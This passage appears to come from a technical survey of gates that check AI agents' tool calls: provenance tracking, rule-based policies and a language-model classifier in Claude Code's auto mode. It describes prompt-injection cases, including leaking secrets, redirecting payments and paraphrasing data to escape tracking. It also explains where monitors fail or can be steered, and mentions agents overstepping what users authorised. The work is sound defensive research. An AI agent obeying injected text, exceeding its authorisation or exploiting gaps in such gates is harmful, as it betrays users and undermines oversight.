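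PACT also made no mistakes in 50 further scenarios, 25 attacks designed with knowledge of the mechanism, 30 attacks written after the contracts were final, and 75 runs of up to 20 steps. Another test varied the level of detail in the contracts. Contracts that treated each call as a single unit let the agent complete 8.3% of harmless tasks. Using one threshold for all arguments raised this to 58.3%, and using thresholds based on each argument's role raised it to 100%. No attack succeeded at any level of detail.

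### AgentDojo with inferred provenance

The researchers then ran PACT on AgentDojo, where software had to infer the roles and sources. They used all 97 user tasks, 27 injection tasks and five models.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Tasks completed, PACT | Attacks stopped, no defence | Attacks stopped, PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 20.6% | 11.3% | 18.6% | 92.6% | 100% |
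| Qwen-plus | 60.8% | 29.9% | 45.4% | 88.9% | 100% |
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% | 96.3% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% | 96.3% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% | 88.9% | 100% |

CaMeL also stopped every attack, so the main result is that PACT completed more tasks, by 7 to 16 percentage points. With every model, PACT still completed fewer tasks than the undefended agent.

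The paper reports 100% security for Qwen-turbo and Qwen-plus in its table but 96.3% in its text. The lower figure would mean that one of the 27 attacks succeeded. A later table reports 96.3% security for a PACT agent that completed 18.6% of tasks. Qwen-turbo completed the same share, so 96.3% may be the right figure for that model.

The security results are weak evidence because the undefended agents already stopped 24 to 26 of the 27 attacks, so PACT could stop at most three more. Even if a tenth of attacks could get past PACT, there would be about a 6% chance that none of 27 would succeed.

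### Removing roles or cross-step tracking

To test whether the roles matter, Fan and colleagues ran PACT on AgentDojo with the same threshold for every argument. Requiring USER everywhere stopped all the attacks, but the agent completed only 14.4% of user tasks. Accepting EXTERNAL everywhere raised completion to 18.6%, a gain of only four tasks, and stopped 92.6% of attacks. With roles, PACT also completed 18.6% of tasks and stopped 96.3% of attacks, only one more attack than when it accepted EXTERNAL everywhere.

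A controlled test showed larger effects. Removing the roles reduced task completion from 100% to 40% and had no effect on security. Removing cross-step tracking, so that PACT saw only the latest source of each value, left task completion at 100% but reduced security to 80%. The successful attacks had passed untrusted text through an intermediate tool, as in the reformatting example.

Two other tests are weaker evidence than their scores suggest. PACT blocked all 1,598 attack calls in the InjecAgent benchmark, but a gate that blocks every call would do the same. In a seven-day trial with 15 tools, PACT blocked all 13 attacks and allowed all 267 harmless calls. That is encouraging for routine work, but a gate that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless calls would still have about a 7% chance of allowing all 267.

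### Who decides the roles and origins

The check before each call simply compares trust levels and sets of sources, and 99% of checks take less than 0.3 milliseconds. Producing the roles and tags that the check relies on is the difficult part.

PACT assigns roles using each tool's name and description and the names and types of its arguments. Fixed rules cover clear cases such as `recipient` or `password`. To find a value's provenance, PACT takes these steps:

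1. It looks for an exact match with something the user wrote or a trusted constant.
2. It looks for an exact match with a field or object that a tool returned.
3. It checks whether the value is a recognisable transformation of a known source.
4. If the origin is still unclear and the argument is authority-bearing, it assigns low trust.
5. For any other argument, it asks a language model, and assigns low trust if the model's confidence is low.

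On 20 real tools that use the Model Context Protocol, this process assigned 87.1% of roles and 77.4% of provenance tags correctly. If its provenance errors were independent, it would trace both arguments of an email correctly only about 60% of the time. Many errors have no effect or only block a harmless call, so the gate wouldn't necessarily give the wrong verdict the other 40% of the time. In the AgentDojo runs, mistakes about roles caused false blocks. The most important remaining weakness was trusting a tool's output too much, which can let an attack through.

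Fan and colleagues also tested PACT with deliberate role errors. It still stopped 94.5% of attacks when 10% of roles were wrong at random, and 88% when half were wrong. When they marked every target as content, it stopped only 40%. Random errors are therefore less dangerous than a systematic one, such as a rule that misclassifies every recipient.

An overall accuracy figure combines dangerous errors with merely annoying ones. Missing an authority-bearing argument is dangerous because a gate that relied on the result would skip the strict check on that argument. In *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026) tested their automatic method on 150 arguments from six third-party connectors, and it missed 25.9% of the authority-bearing ones.

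Origins are hard to trace because models reword what they read. In an example from *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), hidden text on a web page tells an agent to rewrite a confidential patient note in polished language and include it in a research memo. No exact phrase survives, so a tracker that matches strings finds no connection. The paper's system, NeuroTaint, compares meanings instead. But similarity of meaning is a matter of degree, and many legitimate summaries also resemble their sources.

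Untrusted text could steer the gate through these inferences. A web page can't change an argument's role, because PACT takes roles from the tool's description. The language model that classifies provenance is more exposed, since the values it reads may contain an attacker's words. PACT limits this risk by assigning low trust to authority-bearing arguments of unclear origin, but this works only if it has identified their roles correctly. Fan and colleagues say PACT's guarantee doesn't cover attacks that exploit errors in provenance inference.

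### Trusted origins and wrong values

A value can come from a trusted source and still be wrong. Suppose the user mentions both the boss and a client, and the web page causes the model to email the client. The client's address exactly matches text the user wrote, so PACT gives it USER trust and allows the call.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) addresses this problem by distinguishing the source of a value's characters from what influenced the choice of that value. Its system, CXI, records possible influences on each protected field. If untrusted text may have influenced the choice, CXI rejects the call unless trusted code has approved the value for that particular field. This solves the problem in principle, but a cautious record of influence will accumulate over a long task, just as labels do.

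This kind of mistake can happen without an attacker. Ameur and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to send a summary to their manager, but the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. If the contract accepts the directory as a source, a provenance check will allow that address. A gate that checked only provenance allowed the wrong value in all 50 tests of this kind.

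The paper's own system, IntentFlow, compares each value with a list of what the user authorised. It blocked all 50 wrong values and allowed 50 harmless calls, but the researchers supplied the correct list for each test. In use, a language model would write the list from the user's request, and a hand-maintained directory would translate phrases such as "my manager" into addresses. IntentFlow therefore still needs something to interpret the user's words, although that interpreter doesn't have to read the web page. The paper also tested only an approximation of provenance contracts, not PACT itself.

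Some values can't come from the user. A traveller who asks an agent to book a flight doesn't know the flight's code in advance. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) uses a language model to decide which tools may supply each argument, based only on the user's request and the list of tools. In its example, the flight code must come from the flight search. If a hotel listing contains a fake flight code and the agent tries to book it, the enforcement layer doesn't find the code in the flight results and blocks the booking. Trust levels alone wouldn't distinguish the hotel listing from the flight results, because both come from outside services. The fake code would pass if an attacker corrupted the flight results, a case the paper excludes.

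### Harmful content and dangerous tools

Fan and colleagues list two other kinds of attack that PACT doesn't address. One is harmful text in an argument that is allowed to contain untrusted content. The contract lets the web page determine the body, so an attacker can put a fraudulent request in the summary and PACT will deliver it to the boss. IntentFlow has the same weakness. It blocked all 134 attacks on authority-bearing arguments but allowed 24 of 32 attacks on content and similar fields.

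Santos-Grueiro points out that some content, such as software patches, file contents and configuration files, can change what a computer does. CXI treats such content as carrying authority and requires separate approval of its exact effect. For example, a file-writing tool may receive the exact path the user named, but with contents that are a program an attacker wrote. If the contract classifies those contents as ordinary content, checking the path won't catch the attack.

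PACT also doesn't cover the choice of tool. An injected instruction might cause the model to call a tool that deletes a calendar, using only constants that PACT trusts. Every argument would pass, even though the user never asked for the deletion. Preventing this requires a check on whether the call should happen.

PACT's limits show on Agent-SafetyBench, which includes risks from browser interfaces and harmful information as well as prompt injection. PACT blocked 74.7% of the unsafe cases and preserved 39.3% of the harmless ones. It blocked about 90% of cases involving property loss but only 48.1% of those involving misinformation, where the harm is mostly in the content.

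### PACE and provenance from the host's records

*PACE* (Provenance-Aware Capability Enforcement; Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a gate that contains no language model. The gate gets provenance from the host, the software that runs the agent. The host assigns an identifier to each value a tool returns and keeps a map of these values. Before a call, the host freezes the arguments so they can't change during the check, then looks for each one in the map. If an argument matches, PACE links it to the recorded value and its history. Otherwise, the host records it as a new value.

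The wording of the attacker's text can't change the result of this lookup, but the model can break the link between a value and its origin by rewriting the value. PACE also looks for protected information, such as passwords, in a fixed set of simple encodings. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this search misses paraphrases, translations and short fragments. PACT would try to infer the origin in such cases, using a language model if necessary, whereas PACE has no recorded link to follow.

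PACE therefore combines two checks. The path check searches for a recorded route from untrusted or protected data to an unsafe action. The authority check tests whether the user's request permits the action's effects, and ordinary code derives those permissions from the request alone. A recipient with no recorded history must still pass the authority check.

The path check can remove a single untrusted argument instead of blocking the call, but only if the system's operators can guarantee that the call would have happened regardless of that argument. They can rarely guarantee this when a model chose the call, so the check usually blocks the whole call and, on its own, has much the same problem as a flat monitor.

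An ablation on 1,167 cases, all using a local Qwen model, shows how costly this is. These are the results for its 198 AgentDojo cases:

| Checks in use | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% |
| Path check only | 0.0% | 13.6% |
| Authority check only | 0.0% | 64.6% |
| Both | 0.0% | 65.2% |

When PACE uses both checks, it can restore a call that the path check blocked if the authority check approves it. This recovers most of the lost usefulness, but the formal guarantee about paths no longer covers the restored calls. The authority check also stopped more attacks than the path check on PASB, a benchmark for personal agents. There, 41.4% of attacks succeeded without a defence, 31.0% with only the path check and none with only the authority check.

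PACE's main evaluation covered eight benchmarks and three model families. It had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in another 14. These results are for the whole system, and Li and colleagues didn't measure how often the host records the correct origin, so there is no figure to compare with PACT's 77.4%. It remains unclear whether PACE traces origins more accurately or depends on them less.

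Permissions derived from a request can also be too broad. Li and colleagues took 629 AgentDojo pairs of a user task and an attacker's goal, and tested whether the user's request authorised the attacker's goal. The goal failed this test in 375 pairs and passed in 254, including 84 banking pairs, which were more than half of all the banking pairs. They then searched for attacks that adapted to the defence on 30 of the pairs that had failed. The search succeeded on 21 pairs without PACE and on none with it, but it didn't include any of the pairs that had passed.

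## Fixed rules over argument values

Provenance shows where an argument came from, but many policies depend on what a call would do. An airline may forbid cancelling a booking once the customer has flown part of it, even if the customer asks and supplies every argument. To enforce this rule, a gate has to compare the call with the booking record. Ordinary code can do that once someone has written the rule exactly.

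Putting the policy in the agent's prompt is a weaker safeguard. In *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026), a frontier agent with the policy in its prompt still carried out a forbidden call in 13% to 15% of the episodes designed to provoke one.

### How the gate decides

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define a gate as a function:

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

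The function uses no language model and changes nothing in the database. It always returns the same verdict for the same inputs. *Agentao* (2026), a framework for running agents, uses a similar function that also takes the current policy as an input and can return a request for confirmation instead of a decision.

Suppose an agent writes a call to cancel a reservation. The gate takes the reservation number from the call, looks up the fare, booking time, insurance and flights, and compares them with the policy. An email saying that a manager has approved the cancellation has no effect, because the code never reads it. Some rules do apply to text, such as a ban on card numbers in outgoing mail, but the code only looks for the card-number pattern, so the rest of the message can't steer it.

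In one of Reddy and colleagues' test tasks, a customer gives false information about a booking to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gate handled the request correctly in all 16 runs, compared with at most 1 of 16 for agents without it.

A gate like this can still be wrong. The rule that should block a call may be missing or written incorrectly. Even a correct rule gives the wrong answer if the database records it checks are false, so an attacker who can change those records can change the gate's decision without manipulating a model.

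### Four handwritten gates for an airline

Reddy and colleagues tested their gates on the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written policy. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed call, even if the policy forbids it. In 78% of its failures, an agent based on GPT-4o mini left the database in the wrong state without producing an error message.

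The researchers wrote four gates and counted a rejection as correct if the benchmark's reference solution did not include the rejected call.

| Gate | What it blocks | Rejections | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | Cancellations that break the rules on fares, timing, insurance or flown segments | 161 | 161 (100%) |
| Read before write | Changes to a record the agent hasn't read in this session | 90 | 70 (78%) |
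| Baggage allowance | Updates that misprice or remove bags | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| Passenger count | Changes to the number of passengers | 9 | 9 (100%) |

With the gates, the agent's success rate over 50 tasks rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. The gain was almost the same in a repeat with new random seeds. The share of tasks on which the agent succeeded in all five attempts also rose, from 8% to 26%. The gates helped because a forbidden change usually makes the task fail, whereas after a rejected call the agent can try something else. On one task, however, the agent kept getting the same rejection and failed every time.

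Reddy and colleagues attribute almost all of the gain to the cancellation gate. It made most of the correct rejections and was the only gate whose removal lowered the success rate. But removing it from a set of five lowered the rate by only 2 points, so its exact share of the 12-point gain is uncertain. The baggage gate was as deterministic as the others but was almost always wrong. The researchers wrote and tested the gates on the same tasks, so the gates might do less well on new ones.

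These gates fail open, meaning that a call goes ahead if the gate's own code crashes. Reddy and colleagues chose this to avoid blocking harmless calls by accident. That is reasonable for measuring whether gates help a customer-service agent, but risky against an attacker, because any argument that crashes the gate also gets past it. Oathpost's coding-agent hook had a similar gap in Shaw's tests.

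### An owner's limit that an agent's policy cannot widen

People can also write rules about what a tool returns. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, describe out-of-band policy enforcement, in which a boundary outside the agent checks both the call and the response. Its rules are in Cedar, the authorisation language mentioned earlier, with annotations for operations that go beyond allowing or forbidding. The boundary works in stages:

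1. The platform identifies the agent without relying on anything in the call, and a connector translates the call into an action, a resource and named fields.
2. The gate denies the call, permits it or holds it for a decision by someone outside the agent.
3. If the gate permits the call, the boundary may narrow the request, for example by adding a condition to a search or limiting the number of records.
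4. When the response arrives, the boundary removes forbidden records and fields and masks sensitive text before the agent reads anything.

The boundary fails closed if it can't identify the agent or evaluate the policy.

Two people may write policies for the same call. The owner of the data sets the most that any agent may do, and the agent's builder can add a policy for one agent. Millstone and colleagues prove that the builder's policy can't widen the owner's limit. Let T(S) be the set of exchanges that the owner's policy S allows, and T(S, A) the set allowed when the agent's policy A also applies. Then

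T(S, A) ⊆ T(S)

The proof starts with a gate that denies every call unless an owner's rule permits it. Each rule in the agent's policy can then only make the result stricter. The boundary joins search conditions with "and", takes the lower of two record limits, keeps only the fields that both policies allow, and uses the stricter of two gate decisions. For example, if the owner allows an agent to read up to 100 issues from two projects, and the agent's policy allows 500 issues from one of them, the agent can read at most 100 issues from that one project.

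The proof assumes that every call goes through the boundary and that the service behind it applies the combined search conditions correctly. The second assumption failed in 116 test trials, and in 65 of those the simulated service searched more broadly than it should have. Leaving out these trials hardly changed the overall result, but the fault shows that a correct proof about policies doesn't guarantee that the connected software implements them correctly.

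Millstone and colleagues tested the boundary with four models on 71 tasks in simulated versions of the workplace systems Jira and ServiceNow. Every agent in this comparison had six data-handling rules in its prompt.

| Outcome | Prompt only | Prompt and boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Protected data reached the agent | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| An exact protected value appeared in the answer | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| A forbidden change took place | 5.5% | 0.0% |
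| Any of these failures | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Agent fulfilled the request | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Agent completed allowed work safely | 22.0% | 58.9% |

A language model judged the last two outcomes. When the researchers weighted each family of related tasks equally, the boundary reduced the failure rate by 41.2 percentage points, less than the raw difference.

The drop in fulfilled requests overstates the harm to ordinary work. Ten tasks involved forbidden requests and two needed outside approval, so an agent behind the boundary could not fulfil them. Agents fulfilled 71.7% of requests on the 54 tasks where the boundary narrowed the request or response, and 90.0% on the five tasks where it changed neither. Five tasks are too few to estimate how often the boundary would disrupt harmless calls.

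Hiding a value also doesn't prevent an agent from working it out. In four trials, the agent reconstructed a hidden email address from a person's name and the company's usual format. In another, it learned about hidden addresses from the number of search results. Noninterference would rule out these implicit flows, but this boundary does not.

### Compiling a written policy in advance

Most organisations write policies in ordinary language, and translating them into code by hand takes time. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to translate them before the agent goes into service. The model matches each sentence of the policy to a condition from a fixed list and to the tools it should govern. People write the list and the code that tests each condition. NOMOS repeats the translation five times and keeps the rules that appear in most attempts. The gate then applies those rules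 without a model, and each check takes about 3 microseconds.

The gate takes its facts only from tool results and the user's own messages. It ignores anything the agent asserts, so an injected claim that the user approved a payment doesn't count as approval. Yu and colleagues tested attacks that used such claims, and none of 144 attempts reached the attacker's goal.

The translation produced many unusable rules. One policy required the agent to authenticate customers at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it. NOMOS checks for such defects by comparing each rule with the tools' published arguments and a table of which tools can satisfy which conditions. These checks repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for τ²-bench's airline and 13% for its retailer. In a separate test without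 the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could never work properly.

A rule can pass these checks and still be wrong. The model turned an instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment into a rule that forbade requests *while* a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying old conversations and finding that the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs. Replay missed a subtler error in the airline rules. The policy says that customers can't modify basic economy flights but can change cabin, and the compiled rule blocked both. The researchers' handwritten reference rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets could not reveal it. It takes judgment to decide whether a rule matches the meaning of its source, and a later section discusses this.

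On τ²-bench, with an agent based on a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model, the gate reduced the share of database changes that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. The airline agent also made a third as many changes. Its success rate on a single attempt rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, while the retail agent's fell from 52.4% to 50.2%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

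Of the 40 violations that got through in retail, 21 did so because NOMOS had no rule for the two parts of the policy they broke, one of which restricts where refunds may go.

Yu and colleagues also tested the gate against prompt injection on AgentDojo. The benchmark has no written policies, so they wrote one page of policies for each of its four environments. They knew which attacks the benchmark contained, so these results are weaker evidence than those from τ²-bench.

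| Environment | Attack success without gate | Attack success with gate | Harmless tasks completed without gate | Harmless tasks completed with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Workspace | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

The Slack agent became almost useless because the rules allow it to write only to people, channels and addresses that the user has named. Many ordinary Slack tasks involve a channel or link that the agent finds by reading messages. The rules can't distinguish these from ones an attacker planted.

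The zero for banking also leaves out some harmful payments. In 8 of 288 attacks, the injected text led the agent to pay someone already in the user's transaction history. The policy permits payments to known recipients, so the gate allowed these payments, and the benchmark didn't count them because the money never reached the attacker.

The transaction history could also be a source of false state. Yu and colleagues point out that an attacker might send the user a small payment and then appear in the history as a known recipient. They suggest that a policy could count only outgoing payments or require confirmation. AgentDojo's attacks can't create transactions, so the tests don't measure this risk.

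### Writing a policy for each task

A general-purpose assistant can't rely on one fixed set of rules, because the right actions depend on the request. Sending money is appropriate when the user asks for a refund, but not when they ask for a summary of their inbox. Some systems therefore don't set their rules until the user arrives. In *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026), a design for assistants in cars, a model compiles the manufacturer's policy into rules at the start of each conversation, when it can match them to the tools available.

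*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and has a model write a new policy for every task. The model sees only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so a web page or email can't influence the policy. Sapien then enforces the policy on every call.

A Sapien policy describes permitted sequences of calls. Suppose the user asks the agent to refund the person who sent them money last week. The policy can require the agent to list the transactions first, and then allow a payment only if the recipient and amount match a transaction from the past week. The gate reads the transaction list, which might contain an attacker's text, but only as data for a comparison the policy has already fixed. An attacker who changes a transaction could still change the result of the comparison, but text in a transaction can't change the rule.

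Some properties are too vague for code to check, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. For these, the policy can include a yes-or-no question for a language model to answer. The policy's other requirements still apply, so someone who fools that model still can't change a recipient that the policy has fixed.

Tiffany and colleagues tested the policies by assuming that an attacker fully controlled the agent and could fool any model that read the attacker's text. They then checked whether each policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. For comparison, they had models write a simple list of permitted tools for each task.

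| Benchmark | Attacks tested | Ruled out by tool list | Ruled out by Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 per model | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |

Toolathlon's tasks are longer. Tiffany and colleagues wrote attacks for it that misuse tools the task needs, so a list of allowed tools offers little protection. These percentages aren't comparable with NOMOS's attack rates, which also depend on whether the agent falls for the attack.

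More than four-fifths of the attacks that Sapien failed to rule out depended on the meaning of text. In most of these, the harmful part was something the agent wrote, such as the contents of a file or message. Sapien checks calls, so it also can't stop an attacker whose only goal is to make the agent tell the user something false.

Agents completed almost as many tasks with Sapien as without a policy. On AgentDojo, they completed 1 to 5 fewer of the 97 tasks, and on Toolathlon their success rate stayed within 4% of the unrestricted agent's. The main drawback was the time needed to write a policy, which averaged 43 to 100 seconds per AgentDojo task, depending on the model, and was often longer than the task itself took.

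### Verified code with a model at its input

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar et al., 2025) also has a model write the policy in advance, as a Python function. Another step turns the user's security request into formal conditions on the function's inputs and outputs. The program verifier Nagini then tries to prove that the function meets these conditions. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and revises the code.

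The function needs arguments such as a list of recipients or the user's role. As Yu and colleagues note, VeriGuard uses a language model to supply them at run time. The model works them out from the agent's input, its output and any available context. Miculicich and colleagues chose this design because an agent's data may be unstructured and hard for fixed code to interpret.

If s is everything the model reads, f is the model's extraction and p is the verified function, then the verdict is

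verdict = p(f(s))

The proof covers p, but untrusted text in s can affect f. Suppose the policy allows email only to company addresses, and the agent writes a call with an outside address. If text elsewhere in the record leads the model to report a company address instead, p will approve the call because the address it receives is allowed. The gate can therefore be steered even though its rule is fixed and its code is correct. To avoid this, a designer could have ordinary code copy the recipient from the call, but that works only for facts the system already stores in a structured form.

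NOMOS uses ordinary code even to extract some facts from the user's messages, which makes its interpretation crude. It checks whether the user asked for a change by looking for certain verbs, such as "update" or "pay". It once rejected a legitimate request to "add an event" because "add" wasn't on the list.

Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench, which includes prompt injections, poisoned memories and hidden triggers. They compared it with a guard model that received the same information and judged compliance directly. Both defences reduced the average attack success rate across attack types to zero with all four agent models.

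| Agent model | Attack success, no defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack, guard model | Tasks completed under attack, VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9% | 61.7% | 40.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 76.5% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7% | 70.1% | 44.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9% | 99.8% | 68.3% | 85.1% |

The zero attack success rates are weak evidence about whether someone could steer the extraction, because the attacks target the agent. They also don't show what the proof adds, since an unverified guard model stopped every attack too. VeriGuard's advantage here was that it preserved more useful work, which it did by blocking the offending tool call and telling the agent which rule it had broken. When VeriGuard only warned the agent and let it decide what to do, 11.9% of attacks succeeded.

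VeriGuard made no mistakes on an access control test with hospital databases. On a second test, with web tasks and GPT-4o as its model, it caught 99% of forbidden actions, but about 9% of the actions it blocked should have been allowed.

### What an early policy cannot foresee

One AgentDojo banking task shows how timing matters. The user asks the agent to pay a bill and names the file that contains it. The account number appears only in the file, where an attacker can insert instructions to pay a different account. On this task, Yu and colleagues compared NOMOS with Progent, a system in which a model writes a policy for each task and may update it as the agent works.

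NOMOS's rule, which existed before the user made the request, allows payments only to recipients the user has named or who appear in the transaction history. It blocked the attacker's account but also the correct one, so the bill went unpaid. Progent's policy came from the user's request, which contained no account number, so the policy didn't restrict the recipient and the attack succeeded in three runs. Across all the banking tasks, 5.6% of attacks succeeded against Progent and none against NOMOS. Without attacks, the agent completed 62.5% of tasks with Progent and 70.8% with NOMOS, a gap that could be due to chance.

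A policy written after the agent has opened the bill could name the right account, but its author would have to read the attacker's text. Sapien allows this in limited cases. If the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks on a web page, Sapien first permits only a visit to that page and then has a model write the rest of the policy from the page's contents. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the user has delegated the instructions to the page. But they assume in their security analysis that if an attacker controls the page, the new policy permits every call.

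Early policies also fail for more ordinary reasons. One Sapien policy expected a hotel called "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed it as "London Luxury". Others omitted a tool that the agent needed for reading. On Toolathlon, agents resolved 84% of blocked actions within one retry, usually because another route was available. On AgentDojo, an allowed call followed only 17 of 54 refusals, because many of the blocked calls would have made changes the user had requested.

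When a gate's policy doesn't fit the task, the gate could refer the decision to someone outside the agent. Millstone and colleagues' boundary can hold a call for this purpose, but the released version never resumes a held call, so their results don't show how well such decisions would work.

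## Language models as gates

Whether to allow an agent's action sometimes depends on what the user meant, which no rule written in advance can settle. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a program's code, and the agent writes a command that deletes branches from a server the whole team shares. The user may only have meant the copies on their own machine. A language model acting as the gate can read the request and the command and judge whether the request covers the command. But if it also reads the files and web pages that the agent read, text that misled the agent may mislead the gate too.

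One published design uses a language model as the gate but withholds part of the record from it. The fullest account is Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), which describes a gate for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most subscription plans in August 2026 and has revised it several times.

### Rules first, then a model

Claude Code originally asked its user to approve most commands and file changes. Users accepted 93% of these requests, often out of habit, and some turned them off. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. It is a general-purpose language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the March version, instructed to allow or block each call.

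Many calls never reach it. In March, Claude Code sorted calls into three tiers:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run immediately. So do calls that match the user's own allow rules.
2. Edits to files inside the project's directory also run immediately, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. The classifier judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests, outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

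A user's allow rules could defeat the purpose of the third tier. Someone who has approved every command beginning with `python` has in effect approved everything, since a Python program can do whatever a shell command can. Auto mode therefore suspends rules this broad but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a project's tests. In its October 2026 configuration guide, Anthropic warns that even a narrow rule can let a destructive argument bypass the classifier, and offers a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an earlier attack on Claude Code in which a hijacked agent leaked secrets through an ordinary, pre-approved network utility.

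The classifier's policy is a prompt written in ordinary language. In March it had more than twenty default rules against actions such as destroying data, sending it outside, disabling logs and bypassing review on shared systems, with narrow exceptions for routine work. Under this policy, the classifier is supposed to judge the real effect of an action. For example, if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should judge the script.

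Later versions divide the rules into soft ones, which a specific request from the user can override, and hard ones, which it can't. The built-in hard rule forbids sending sensitive data outside. The model still decides whether a hard rule applies to a given call, so it can fail to enforce one. For actions that must never run, Anthropic directs administrators to a separate list of deny rules, which ordinary code checks before the classifier runs. That code reliably matches the commands its rules describe, but it may not recognise the same action written another way. The model is more likely to recognise it, but may also miss it.

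According to Anthropic's online documentation as of late November 2026, Claude Code's gate fails closed, meaning it denies a call if the classifier's verdict is unreadable or never arrives.

### What the classifier reads

In the March design, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes everything else, including the agent's prose, tool results and even the short description the agent attaches to a call.

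Anthropic removed the agent's prose from the classifier's input so that the agent can't argue for its own actions. An agent might write that a target definitely belongs to it, or that the user implicitly approved the step earlier, and a classifier that read this might treat the claim as true. Removing the tool results is the main defence against prompt injection at this point, because hostile text usually enters through them.

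Let u be the user's messages, c the tool calls, m the agent's prose and t the tool results. The gate's verdict is

verdict = G(u, c)

If u and c stay the same, no change to m or t can affect what the classifier reads. This meets the condition for a gate free of steering, at least for text in m and t, and it holds however gullible the classifier is. A fixed rule over argument values has the same property. But the agent writes c after reading t, so the full picture is closer to

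verdict = G(u, A(u, t))

where A stands for the agent. Hostile text can still reach the gate by changing the call.

Anthropic's example shows why this is often enough. A file contains an instruction to post the project's `.env` file, which typically holds passwords and keys, to a web address for "validation". If the agent complies, the classifier sees the resulting command but not the instruction. The command sends secrets to an address the user never mentioned, which is a reason to block it regardless of what prompted it.

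The same argument applies to an agent that pursues its own goal without an outside attacker. The agent can't persuade the classifier, and hiding its reasoning doesn't help if the action itself breaks a rule. If the action looks harmless and only the reasoning is suspicious, the classifier will miss it. Anthropic suggests monitoring the agent's reasoning separately for these cases.

### Three versions of the input

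Anthropic tried other inputs before settling on this one. Adding the agent's prose and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, in which an agent that is trying to help goes beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic's explanation is that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing. Given only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions the user had plainly asked for, because without the user's messages it could not tell when a deletion was the purpose of the task.

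The article gives no figures for this comparison, so the size of the differences is unknown, and the set of overeager actions is small, at 52. Those actions involved no attacker, so the comparison doesn't measure how far hostile text could steer a classifier that reads tool results. The case for withholding tool results to prevent steering rests instead on the structure of the design. In the comparison, withholding them didn't reduce accuracy on overeager actions, which was far from obvious beforehand. Demirkiran and Ernstberger's tests of guard models are similar in that Claude Sonnet 5 raised fewer false alarms when it couldn't read the agent's explanations.

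The classifier's inputs have changed somewhat since March. When Claude Code itself sends the requests, the classifier now skips read-only lookups and reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now review the calls instead.

A project's CLAUDE.md is usually stored with its code, so the person running the agent may not have written it. Anthropic trusts this file more than classifier settings stored in the project's directory, which the classifier ignores because a downloaded project could otherwise supply its own allow rules. The protection against steering therefore depends on how trustworthy the author of CLAUDE.md is.

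Agents that delegate work raise a similar problem. When Claude Code starts a subagent, the main agent writes the subagent's instructions. These replace the user's messages in the transcript that the classifier reads, so everything the subagent does could look authorised. Claude Code has the classifier check the task before the subagent starts, while the transcript still shows that the main agent, not the user, chose it. The classifier also reviews the subagent's work at the end, in case something the subagent read has hijacked the subagent. If the classifier finds a problem, the main agent still receives the results, with a warning.

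### The price of withholding results

Suppose a user says "cancel my job", and the agent searches a shared computing cluster, picks the job with the closest name and writes a command to cancel job abc123. The classifier receives the request and the command but not the output of the agent's query, so it can't determine whether the agent found that identifier or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for resistance to prompt injection.

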